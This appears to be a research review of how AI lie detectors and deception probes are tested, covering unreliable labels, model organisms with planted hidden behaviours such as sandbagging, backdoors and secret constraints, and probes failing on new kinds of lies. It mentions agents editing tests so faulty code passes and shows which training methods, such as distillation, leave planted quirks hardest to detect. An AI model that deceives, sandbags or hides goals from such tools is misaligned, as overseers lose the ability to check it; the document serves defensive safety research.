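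Researchers can also train a belief into a model, so that they should know what it believes. One technique trains the model on many invented documents that treat some false claim as fact. Smith and colleagues were at first optimistic about this, then concluded that it only replaces the problem of finding out what a model believes with the problem of checking whether the training worked. The training doesn't always produce the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check for it by asking the model.

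Researchers could instead study deception that nobody set out to create. If an AI agent edits a software test so that its faulty code passes, that action is better evidence of what it believes than a remark in a chat. Smith and colleagues favour more work of this kind, but warn that natural cases often have more possible explanations than artificial ones, and that current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

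Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found a case that no researcher had planted to test a lie detector, and in which there is some evidence of what the models believe. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3 models frequently make false statements about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they know the facts and suppress them. However, an occasional correct answer shows only that the information is somewhere in the model, not that the model believed it each time it said the opposite.

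The last option is to hope that detectors built on simple cases will also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues think this may succeed, but nobody can currently test it because examples of strategic deception are lacking. Without such a test, a developer would struggle to justify an expensive step, such as pausing a model's release, based on a detector's output.

Even a correct label might not correspond to any single thing that a probe could find. Angelou and Smith, in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), point out that "deceptive" describes a system in terms of beliefs and desires, while a probe measures activations. Nothing guarantees that one pattern of activations corresponds to the description. They borrow Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. Deception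 could likewise lie in the way many processes fit together.

A researcher who has worked on several lie-detection tests replied to Smith and colleagues online, agreeing that the difficulties are real and saying that they had slowed the researcher's own work. The researcher is still optimistic, mainly because one option is to detect statements that a model believes to be false. For many factual claims, though not all, the researcher thinks experiments can establish whether a model believes them, and that it should then be possible to detect false statements about them. One of the researcher's own papers originally got this definition wrong, and the researcher says criticism from the DeepMind team helped to fix it.

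The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they want labels for different things. The optimistic case is strongest for facts about the world, such as the capital of France, because researchers can question a model about them in dozens of unrelated settings. It is weaker for statements like "I have no hidden goals", which safety researchers most want to check, because a model that lies about its goals may do so in every setting.

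Another commenter questioned the distinction between role play and sincerity. A language model can imitate almost any author or character before a developer trains it to act as an assistant, so it is unclear whether the assistant is the model's real self and the other characters are roles. On this view, the important question is whether the model would drop a deceptive role once the stakes were high.

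Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled copies of a model play a game in which lying helps, and one of them gets a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. Participants at the FAR.AI workshop proposed similar tests with Liar's Poker and Among Us, and a debate in which a judge uses the detector to help reach the right conclusion. A detector might still succeed by learning features of the game instead of detecting lies. In Werewolf, for example, it could do well by identifying the players who are secretly werewolves, since they have more reason to lie. Smith and colleagues also found that current models struggle to lie in games without writing out their reasoning, and an opponent who can read that reasoning hardly needs a detector.

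### How researchers check for a hidden belief

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

| Family | What the models do | Evidence of a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Perform badly unless the prompt contains a password | Behaviour only |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | Behaviour only |
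| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours and resist confessing | Behaviour only |
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word but never write it | The hints identify a word that never appeared in training |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction while denying that they can read it | They follow the instruction although its decoded text never appeared in training |
| Soft-Trigger | Answer badly when the prompt contains a phrase of a certain type | Phrases that were absent from training also work |
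| Gender Secret | Assume the user's gender and deny knowing it | The assumption affects answers to questions that do not ask about gender |

The creators of the top three model families checked only that the models behaved as intended. Cooney and colleagues say this is because most creators wanted to test methods of auditing models, not lie detectors. The Sandbagging Auditing Games paper says that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The evidence for Taboo, Secret Side Constraint and Soft-Trigger is better, but a model could have learned a broad rule linking certain inputs to certain outputs without representing any secret. Of the seven families, Gender Secret has the strongest evidence.

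Asking the models is not a reliable check either. Many of these organisms use Llama 3.3 70B as their base model, and Cooney and colleagues found that it gives false confessions. Before any extra training, it answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective. It also admitted to each of four AuditBench behaviours, none of which it had learned, in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A confession from a Llama organism is therefore weak evidence that it can accurately report how its training changed it.

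Cooney and colleagues checked their own organisms in two ways. They first read the written reasoning behind each reply and kept only the replies whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This check is not conclusive, because the training examples also contained written reasoning, which the original prompts had told the model to write. An organism could have learned to write "I know the user is female" out of habit, without the sentence affecting what it does next.

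They therefore tested whether the belief changed the organism's behaviour on tasks outside its training. The tasks included no questions about the belief, but the belief was relevant to completing them. One task was to translate a phrase into French, using word endings that depend on the user's gender. For the organisms that underperformed in maths, one task was a hedge-fund interview puzzle with a maths problem hidden in it.

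On average, the gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of these cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. The male version from Liars' Bench, an earlier set of tests for lie detectors, assumed that the user was male in 49%. An older organism trained to believe that its user was female assumed the user was *male* 23% of the time, which suggests that the belief had not been instilled. None of these models would be expected to reach 100%, because a sensible answer often doesn't depend on the user's gender.

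The comparison somewhat favours the new organisms, because Cooney and colleagues counted an assumption whether it appeared in the answer or in the written reasoning. The older models wrote no reasoning, so there were fewer places where a belief could appear. The extra test also covered only the gender and maths organisms, which make up three of the seven types of hidden behaviour. For the other four types, the evidence of belief is mainly the written reasoning.

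### Researchers can only certify lies that show somewhere

How much proof researchers need of a model's beliefs depends on what they want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several for finding bad behaviour. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general could do this, so labels based on behaviour are good enough. They also describe a strong hope, that a detector will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". To test a detector for that purpose, researchers have to prove what the models in the test believe.

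Proving that a statement is a lie by exposing the model's hidden belief is circular, because exposing that belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that someone can already detect in at least one setting, and the most worrying lies might not be detectable in any.

Testing only on cases that can be labelled particularly helps detectors that use the same evidence as the labels. As an invented example, suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its written reasoning reveals the hidden belief in 60 of them. If only those 60 are labelled, the test overstates how well a chain-of-thought judge detects all 100, because the judge does badly on the other 40. The test doesn't overstate the accuracy of a probe that does equally well on both groups.

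| | Belief appears in reasoning (60 lies) | Belief does not appear (40 lies) | All 100 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge catches | 54 (90%) | 4 (10%) | 58% |
| Probe catches | 39 (65%) | 26 (65%) | 65% |

Researchers who use the model's written reasoning to verify its beliefs will keep the 60 lies and discard the other 40. They will report that the judge catches 90% and the probe 65%, although the probe catches more lies overall. Other sources of labels would favour other detectors. If researchers established beliefs from activations, probes would do better. Smith and colleagues note that if the label were a language model's verdict on the full transcript, that model would score 100% by definition.

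Keeping the evidence behind the labels away from the detector helps, as when a probe gets only the organism's final answer. But the discarded lies are still missing from the test, and the remaining ones may be easier for every method to detect. Cooney and colleagues leave open whether a belief that one method can expose also becomes easier for other methods to detect. If it does, even the probe's 65% would overstate its performance on lies that never show up in the reasoning.

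Researchers can look for a model's beliefs in more places, but some techniques risk creating the beliefs they are meant to reveal. One is to write the first few words of a model's reply and let it continue. An opening such as "The answer is" probably doesn't change the model's beliefs, but one that contains part of the answer may. Another technique is to use new training to undo the training that made a model secretive, and then question it. This can put a belief back into the model if the new training data mentions it.

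### Wrong labels and their effect on scores

Even labels that researchers have checked can be unstable. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They asked each question neutrally and then under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. They then gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, all the available information about the right answers and had it decide whether each example was a lie. About 25% of the labels changed. In the self-sycophancy category, where a model favours statements because they appear to be its own, 46% changed.

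Much of the problem was randomness. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it when a user expresses an opinion, either towards the user's view or away from it. The original rule counted every change towards the user's view as flattery, including those that happened by chance.

If every example is either a lie or not, then wherever the old and new labels differ, one of them must be wrong, though the change alone doesn't show which. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 25%, and to at least 46% for self-sycophancy. For comparison, two sets of labels assigned by coin toss would disagree 50% of the time.

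Hopkins and colleagues preferred GPT-5's labels because they agreed better with a human's, but the evidence for this is limited. One person labelled about ten examples in each of seven categories, none of them self-sycophancy. GPT-5 matched this person on all ten examples of ordinary flattery, eight of ten factual lies and six of ten lies in games. Eight matches out of ten are consistent with a true agreement rate from about 44% to 97%. GPT-5 was also instructed not to infer intent, so its labels mostly record whether a statement conflicts with the available evidence, which is only part of what makes it a lie.

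Cooney and colleagues found more ordinary errors in the Liars' Bench version of Harm Pressure, the test with the biology questions. A model counts as lying in this test if it answers correctly under harmless wordings and wrongly under the threatening one, so the label depends on the answer key. They estimated that roughly a third of the questions had a wrong or ambiguous key. An automated check of the answers from Llama 3.3 70B disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. The check also makes errors, but careful construction does seem to help. Among the labels that Wang and colleagues produced for a separate version of the test, the check flagged only one as plainly wrong, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct.

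A label of "honest" can also be wrong because a test checks only one claim. In a MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know about rodents in the building. One model said the staff knew, but it invented a pest-control company and claimed that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK labeled the reply honest because it did not deny the fact under test.

Such errors limit the score that any detector can achieve. Suppose a test set has 100 replies labelled as lies, but 10 of them are honest. A perfect detector flags only the 90 real lies. The 10 honest replies count as misses because they are labelled as lies, so the detector's measured true positive rate is 90%.

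More generally, let a be the share of "lie" labels that belong to honest replies, and b the share of "honest" labels that belong to lies. If the mislabelled replies are otherwise typical, then

measured TPR = (1 − a) × TPR + a × FPR

measured FPR = (1 − b) × FPR + b × TPR

Subtracting the second line from the first shows how the errors affect balanced accuracy (BA):

measured BA − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (BA − 0.5)

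Wrong labels therefore pull every score towards chance. If the automated check of Harm Pressure was always right, a is 0.34 and b is 0.13, and a perfect detector would have a measured balanced accuracy of about 0.77. A detector that scored 0.65 against these labels would have a true balanced accuracy of about 0.78. A poor result on a badly labelled test may thus be due more to the labels than to the detector.

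Labelling errors make very low false positive rates especially hard to confirm. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.07% for half of its alarms to be real. But if even 1% of the replies labelled honest are lies, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 1%, about fourteen times the required rate.

The formula no longer holds when the errors follow a pattern, because a detector can learn the pattern. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that this happened with flattery, where a detector trained on the labels may have learned only to recognise agreement with the user. Suppose researchers label every switch to the user's opinion as a lie, but 10% of the switches are due to chance. A detector that flags every switch will have a measured true positive rate of 100%, while a better detector that flags only the real lies will score 90%.

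## Models with planted behaviours as test cases

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble over labels by training the behaviour into a model themselves. If they train such a "model organism" to recommend Italian food whenever a conversation turns to cooking, they know what an investigator should find. They can then give the model to someone who doesn't know and see whether a tool helps that person find the behaviour. The label applies to the whole model rather than to each statement, and it covers only what the model does, not whether it holds a matching belief. Whether it holds one matters a great deal if the planted behaviour is lying, but hardly at all if it is recommending food.

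InterpBench, a collection of networks released in 2024, took the idea further by planting known mechanisms as well as known behaviours. Each network was trained to carry out a known algorithm in known parts of the network, so researchers could check whether a tool picked out the right parts. The networks were tiny compared with a chatbot, though, and most performed toy tasks.

The main argument for planted behaviours is that they replace several doubts about a tool's findings with one. When a tool indicates that a commercial model has a hidden goal, a sceptic can ask whether the goal exists, whether the tool found it or its user guessed it, and whether the user saw what they expected to see. Researchers who plant a behaviour know the correct answer, can hide it from the investigator, and can run the same tool on a model without the behaviour. The remaining doubt is whether the planted behaviour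 resembles one that arises by itself, which researchers can study by planting the same behaviour in different ways and measuring what changes.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

Most researchers fine-tune a finished chatbot, meaning they train it further on a small set of examples. One widely used model organism gives bad advice about cakes. It recommends an oven at 450°F instead of 350°F, butter straight from the freezer and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Researchers could plant these errors in at least four ways.

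- **Example transcripts.** The training data consists of questions about cakes and replies that contain the errors. The model learns to reproduce the replies token by token.
- **Synthetic documents.** The organism learns from invented articles and advertisements that take the errors for granted, and never sees a conversation in which an assistant gives the bad advice.
- **Preference pairs.** Each question comes with two replies, one with an error and one without, and the model learns to favour the one with the error.
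- **Distillation.** A model that already gives the bad advice, called the teacher, answers a set of questions. A second model, the student, learns from the teacher's answers.

The usual method for preference pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For any reply, let its gain be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write it now than before training. For each pair, training tries to reduce

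loss = −log σ(β × [gain of preferred reply − gain of rejected reply])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two gains. If the two replies differ only in the oven temperature, what they share, such as their tone and layout, largely cancels out. Training on transcripts has no such comparison, so the model learns the style of the replies along with the error.

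### Traces of narrow training

In a typical model organism's training data, nearly every example is about the same thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this leaves traces in the model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran organisms and their base models on 10,000 samples of random web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the base model's activations from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the samples.

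They turned this average difference into words in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that gets a model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They also added it to the organism's activations while the organism answered unrelated requests, a technique called steering. For the cake organism, the predicted tokens included "culinary". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake organism began a text about a cake-baking method. Another organism had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and its tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

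Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent built on GPT-5, which could also question both models. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. The 33 organisms in the study came from seven base models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the effect is not limited to one model.

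Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example involves cakes, the model can do well by keeping the idea of cakes active all the time. When they removed the average difference from an organism's activations, it got worse at predicting its training data and better at predicting unrelated text, which fits this explanation. A model that picked up a hidden goal during broad training might have no such constant signal, so a tool that relies on that signal to succeed on organisms could fail on that model.

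The obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that this removed most of the trace, but it sometimes stopped the model from fully learning the behaviour. They could not rule out other side effects of narrow training.

### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a tool's success depends on how the organism was made. The study used three harmless quirks: the cake errors, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. The base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, were both small and open.

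Six of their seven training methods start from a finished chatbot and train it on transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh uses OLMo's original training data, which its developers have published. They changed or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs and reran the whole stage of training that used them. The model then learns the quirk as a small part of ordinary training, which is closer to how a commercial model might acquire one.

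Combining three quirks, seven methods and two base models gives 42 model organisms. Another 19 came from repeating the cake training with the data in different orders and the submarine training with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

An organism that shows its quirk more often may be easier to catch, however it was made. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On 435 relevant prompts, the typical rate was about 30% for cake errors, 9% to 15% for Italian food, and about 75% for submarines. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the average was 0.14%. They also asked a language model to guess each quirk from the organism's ordinary replies, and it mostly failed. They left the submarine organisms trained on documents out of the main results because the guesser did moderately well on the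 OLMo versions.

They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. A model's last step normally turns the final layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies that step to activations from an earlier layer, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes between layers. In the main tests, they applied each tool to the difference between the organism and its base model. For oracles and steering, a language model that had not been told the quirk had to guess it from the output. The two lenses had an easier test, in which a judge that had been told the quirk looked for related tokens.

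Model organisms that behaved almost identically differed widely in how easily tools could identify their quirks. When tested with oracles and steering, organisms made by adding the quirk to OLMo's original preference data scored lowest or nearly lowest for every quirk and both base models. Otherwise, the training method that made one quirk easy to identify did not reliably do so for another, and the rankings of methods could also change with the base model or the tool. A tool that identifies a quirk in organisms trained on transcripts may therefore miss the same quirk in organisms trained on preference pairs, or the reverse.

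Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable reduction with as little as one unrelated example for every ten about the planted behaviour, while Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts. A model trained on mixed data may be more like a normal model in some respects, but it isn't necessarily a harder test.

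When another language model wrote the submarine examples from scratch instead of rewriting existing conversations, the organisms mentioned submarines at a similar rate but were generally less readable. The order of the examples made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between methods are not just random variation between training runs. However, Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of order only on the cake quirk, which their tools read poorly anyway.

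### Distilled organisms

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models by distillation, each until it showed the quirk about as often as its teacher. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up traits from data that never mentions them, as the cat-loving model did from numbers.

Students of trained teachers were on average 2.5 times less readable by activation oracles than organisms trained directly.

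| How the organism acquired its quirk | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk added to the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

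The lowest figure may be little better than chance. To see how often a wrong guess would pass, Szablewski and colleagues had the judge for one quirk grade guesses about organisms with a different quirk. They put the upper limit on this rate at between 2.7% and 6.4% for one of the two OLMo layers they used, and at zero for the other.

They suggest that artificial training data has an unnatural style, which leaves its own mark on a model. A student learns from replies in the teacher's normal style, so it acquires the quirk without the mark. They did not test this directly. It would fit the poor results for students of preference-trained teachers, since preference pairs that differ only in the quirk teach the teacher little about style in the first place.

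Distillation also takes fewer resources, because it does not require rerunning a whole stage of a model's development or having the developer's data. Students of teachers that had learned from preference pairs after their normal training were at least as hard to read as organisms with the quirk in the original preference data. Accuracy was 6.0% on the students and 10.8% on the organisms.

Tools generally did better when they could compare the organism with its base model, which an outsider examining a commercial model usually can't do. For the Italian food quirk, the oracle's accuracy varied greatly between training methods when it had the comparison and was roughly constant when it did not. Some of the training method's effect may therefore be visible only when the two models are compared, and matter less to an investigator who has just one.

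These results are good evidence that a tool's score can depend on how researchers made the model organism. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a modern commercial model, because both base models are very small and a fondness for submarines is very different from a concealed goal.

### Checking whether training damaged the model

A model organism can show the right behaviour and still be a poor test case if training has harmed it in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives an example from Pando, a set of organisms that decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. Some of them were trained to answer only "yes" or "no", so they give no reason when asked to explain a decision. An investigator would have more trouble with them than with normal models that had the same rule, but only because they can no longer hold a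 conversation.

Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for a model with a planted behaviour: it should show the behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce outputs that look natural. They measure each by comparing the model with its base model.

| Criterion | Measurement | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | How often the organism shows the behaviour on prompts with the trigger, and on matching prompts without it | Often with the trigger, rarely without |
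| Abilities kept | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | Same as the base model |
| Abilities kept | Score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat tasks that a language model grades | Same as the base model |
| Natural written reasoning | How often a judge can tell the organism's reasoning on school maths problems from the base model's | 50%, which is chance |
| Natural activations | Share of tokens related to the planted behaviour when Minder and colleagues' method is applied to random text | 0% |

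For an organism with a speciality, such as medicine, they add a test of knowledge in that field. None of the 11 earlier projects they reviewed had fully reported its organisms' general chat ability. They also cite a June 2026 post by Tan and colleagues, who found that many published organisms had become worse at following instructions and had less coherent preferences.

Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the Pando organisms. On average, the organisms kept 85.7% of the base model's chat score but only 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning, so the judge could identify their reasoning about 77% of the time. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with preference pairs, the new organisms scored much better on chat and natural reasoning, and slightly better on general knowledge.

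They also made their own model organisms by planting three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B. One model favours diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favours low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, the training data included cases with the patient's sex, age or race changed and the correct answer restored, so that the model would learn to respond to that detail rather than always choose the same kind of answer.

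Preference training with DPO preserved more medical knowledge than training on example answers. The advantage was between 0.10 and 0.17 for the three biases, on a scale where 1 is the base model's accuracy. DPO rewards only the difference between two replies, so both can become less likely during training. To counter this, Wang and colleagues added a term that directly rewards the preferred reply. Without this term, the average rate of the age bias fell from 63% to 17%, and 43% of the model's responses contained no usable answer.

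In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, adding ordinary chat data made the written reasoning less natural. One chat dataset contained many formatted lists, and bullet points appeared in 11.1% of the resulting models' reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the base model. The organisms trained without chat data already had almost no readable trace in their activations, so adding it could do little to reduce the trace. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to.

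They recommend merging instead. After training, they average the organism's parameters, or weights, with those of the base model:

W = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_organism

Setting q to 1 gives the trained organism, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. For the age bias in one organism, lowering q to 0.8 barely changed how often the behaviour appeared, and it became too rare only at 0.6 or below. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's level, and natural reasoning rose from 91% to 100%. Merging produced the best combined score for each of the three biases. It also requires no further training, so researchers can try many values of q and keep the lowest at which the behaviour is still frequent enough.

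Merging moves the model closer to the base model, and most of the measurements give higher scores to models that are closer to the base model. A high score after merging is therefore partly a result of how realism is measured. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements only approximate realism, and that researchers could improve the scores without making an organism more realistic.

### Are realistic organisms harder to read?

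Szablewski and colleagues found that organisms made by more realistic training were often less readable. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of the same OLMo organisms and found that the ones closer to the base model were more readable by the logit lens. An organism's MMLU score and its logit-lens score had a rank correlation of 0.76, after adjusting for differences between the three quirks.

The two findings are compatible, mainly because they concern different tools. The 0.76 correlation came from a logit lens applied to the organism's own activations, with no base model for comparison. When the lens was applied to the difference between the two models, the correlation was only 0.16. For activation oracles, the correlation was −0.08 with the base model and −0.31 without it. None of these last three figures was clearly different from zero. Szablewski and colleagues' finding comes mainly from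 oracles and steering applied to the difference. The same organism can rank very differently under the logit lens and oracles. For example, the submarine organism with the quirk in its original preference data kept its full MMLU score and had the highest logit-lens score of the five organisms with that quirk, but it was among the least readable by oracles.

The papers also use different standards of realism, and an organism could meet either one without meeting the other. Szablewski and colleagues consider an organism realistic if it acquired its quirk in the way a normal model might. Wang and colleagues judge realism by how closely the finished model resembles the base model.

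Wang and colleagues conclude that differences in training account for most of the 0.76 correlation between MMLU and logit-lens scores, so it doesn't show that greater ability makes a quirk easier to read. When a preference-trained organism is paired with one that has the same quirk but was trained on transcripts or documents, the preference-trained one has the higher MMLU score about 90% of the time and the higher logit-lens score about 96% of the time. With only 19 organisms, the correlation's 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 0.39 to 0.92.

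It is also doubtful how much of the logit-lens score reflects the quirk. The highest scores on the organisms' own activations came from a middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found nothing above the level expected by chance. Even the best submarine organism gave related tokens less than 0.1% of the total probability. Its most common "submarine" token was "/sub", which could just as well come from the HTML tag for subscripts. An organism close to the base model may simply retain more of that model's usual vocabulary, some of which happens to match the quirk.

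Wang and colleagues have better evidence from Pando, where they could compare two organisms with the same hidden rule. An AI agent was given ten of an organism's decisions and a tool's output, and tried to work out the rule. The logit lens tended to help more when retraining had restored more of the organism's general knowledge and chat ability. In one case, the rule depended heavily on a car's brand. After retraining, the average rank of "BMW" in the lens's output improved from about 23 to 8 for cars the model rejected because they were BMWs, and the agent's accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76. But of nine methods, only the logit lens showed a robust relationship of this kind.

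In a simpler analysis of the original Pando organisms, six of the nine methods misleadingly seemed to work better on more capable organisms. One of the six gave the agent only the ten decisions, so the organism's general ability could not have affected the result. The pattern appeared because some rules were simpler than others, and a simple rule is both easier to guess and less damaging to plant. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for these differences, no reliable correlation remained. Comparing organisms with different planted behaviours can therefore make realism and readability seem linked when they are not.

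Their medical organisms also gave mixed results. Among those with the gender bias, better chat ability correlated with fewer relevant tokens in the Jacobian lens (−0.40). Among those with the race bias, better medical accuracy correlated with more of them (0.49). Researchers therefore have to measure an organism's difficulty separately for each tool, rather than infer it from how natural the organism is.

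### What a sound set of planted cases needs

A benchmark with many quirks can still have little variety if its creators planted all of them in the same way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several training methods and base models for each quirk. Researchers could also hold out a training method, as they can a type of behaviour. For example, they could tune a tool on model organisms trained on transcripts and documents, then test it on those trained on preference pairs.

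Organisms in a comparison should show the behaviour about equally often, and researchers should publish the rate. Otherwise a tool may seem to perform badly on one training method only because the quirk is weaker. Szablewski and colleagues matched the rates within each quirk but did not vary them, so they could not tell how quickly a tool's accuracy falls as a behaviour becomes rarer. They suggest training each quirk at several strengths. Merging might produce these strengths without new training, since lowering q eventually weakens the behaviour, though it also reduces whatever else training changed.

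Every model organism needs a check for damage, especially the hardest ones. A detection tool may fail on a distilled student because the quirk is well hidden or because the student is abnormal in some other way. Szablewski and colleagues checked that their students wrote coherently and excluded the one that did not. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 organisms, but none were students, so there is less evidence about the students' general knowledge and reasoning.

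The set also needs models without the quirk, to show how often a tool raises a false alarm. Szablewski and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that researchers then label. They ran the autoencoders on prompts about food or military matters and looked for features related to the quirk. When they made no comparison with a base model, the original Gemma model scored above chance for both quirks, even though nobody had trained it to have either. A military question probably activates features related to submarines in any model. If they had tested only models with planted quirks, they might have counted the above-chance scores as a success.

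Finally, the set should include some hard cases, and students of preference-trained teachers are a convenient source. It should also include easier organisms with the same quirk, because hard cases alone would be of little use for comparing tools if every tool scored close to zero. Szablewski and colleagues changed only one late stage of training, and they expect a behaviour learned earlier, from large amounts of general text, to be harder to detect. Even the hardest organisms in their study may therefore be easier than natural cases.

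## Lie detectors tested beyond the cases they were built on

Early tests of probes were encouraging. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to write insecure code or insult the user. The researchers built the probes without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, using only generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probes reached AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked for several base models, triggers and training methods.

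Anthropic's explanation was that these models' activations differ sharply depending on whether a prompt will trigger the bad behaviour. That may be because researchers trained a single switch into each model. A model that learned to deceive in another way may have no such switch for a probe to find.

### From one kind of lie to another

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies*, it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, in seven datasets. Two come from models trained to lie, and the other five use prompts. The table shows the AUROC of a standard deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B's replies in those five. Kretschmar and colleagues built their probe at layer 20, and *The Geometry of Lies* adds one built the same way at layer 40.

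| Dataset | The lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model claims the opposite of how it usually describes itself | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | The prompt tells the model to deceive about a simple fact | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | The model hides that it traded shares on inside information | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model gives a wrong answer to a user who states a harmful purpose | 0.41 | 0.68 |
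| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model tells such a user that it does not know the answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |

At layer 20, the probe is excellent on three datasets but tends to score honest replies higher than lies on the other two. Layer 40 corrects the ranking for the harm-pressure datasets but reverses it for insider trading. A researcher who tuned the probe on the first three datasets would have chosen layer 20. That probe would have ranked an honest reply above a lie 88% of the time on false denials of knowledge.

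This happened with more than one model. EleutherAI, an AI research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, later ran five of its probes on a wide collection of deception datasets. Each probe worked very well on some datasets but ranked lies below honest replies on at least one other. A tester can easily fix a reversed probe, but needs labelled lies of the new kind to discover that it is reversed.

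Even the 0.94 in the table is less impressive than it looks. In 125 of the 139 lies in that dataset, the model says it does not know the answer, but it says so in only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. *The Geometry of Lies* also tests 1,000 random directions in the activations, and about one in forty scored above 0.926. This comparison takes little compute and shows when a dataset is easy for reasons that have little to do with lying.

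Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as probes on instructed deception alone, then tested them on the convincing game and the two harm-pressure datasets. With the most data and the deepest access to activations, the average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed deception and 0.67 on the other datasets. For Llama, the gap was smallest on the convincing game, whose prompts can also tell the model to lie. On harm-pressure choice, the probes for Llama and Mistral performed at chance.

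More training data sometimes made these probes worse at catching new kinds of lie. Their AUROC on unfamiliar lies stayed level up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined slightly, while their AUROC on familiar lies kept rising. Testing only on familiar lies would have missed the decline. More access to the model could also hurt. On harm-pressure choice, probes that used activations along with the text and a summary of the token probabilities did slightly worse than probes that used only the latter two. These effects were small, and in a few combinations of model and dataset more data helped.

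Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found similar failures in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The study used three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, deceptive role play, and statements in MASK that contradict the model's beliefs. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of deception it was trained on. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, a probe trained on false factual answers scored 0.15 on MASK. One trained on role play scored 0.77 on false factual answers and 0.22 on MASK.

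Retraining the probes at the layer best suited to the new kind of lie did not help on average. The size of the transfer failure is uncertain because the six transfer scores in Kumar's main table average 0.42 for the largest model, while the layer analysis starts from 0.60 for what should be the same comparison.

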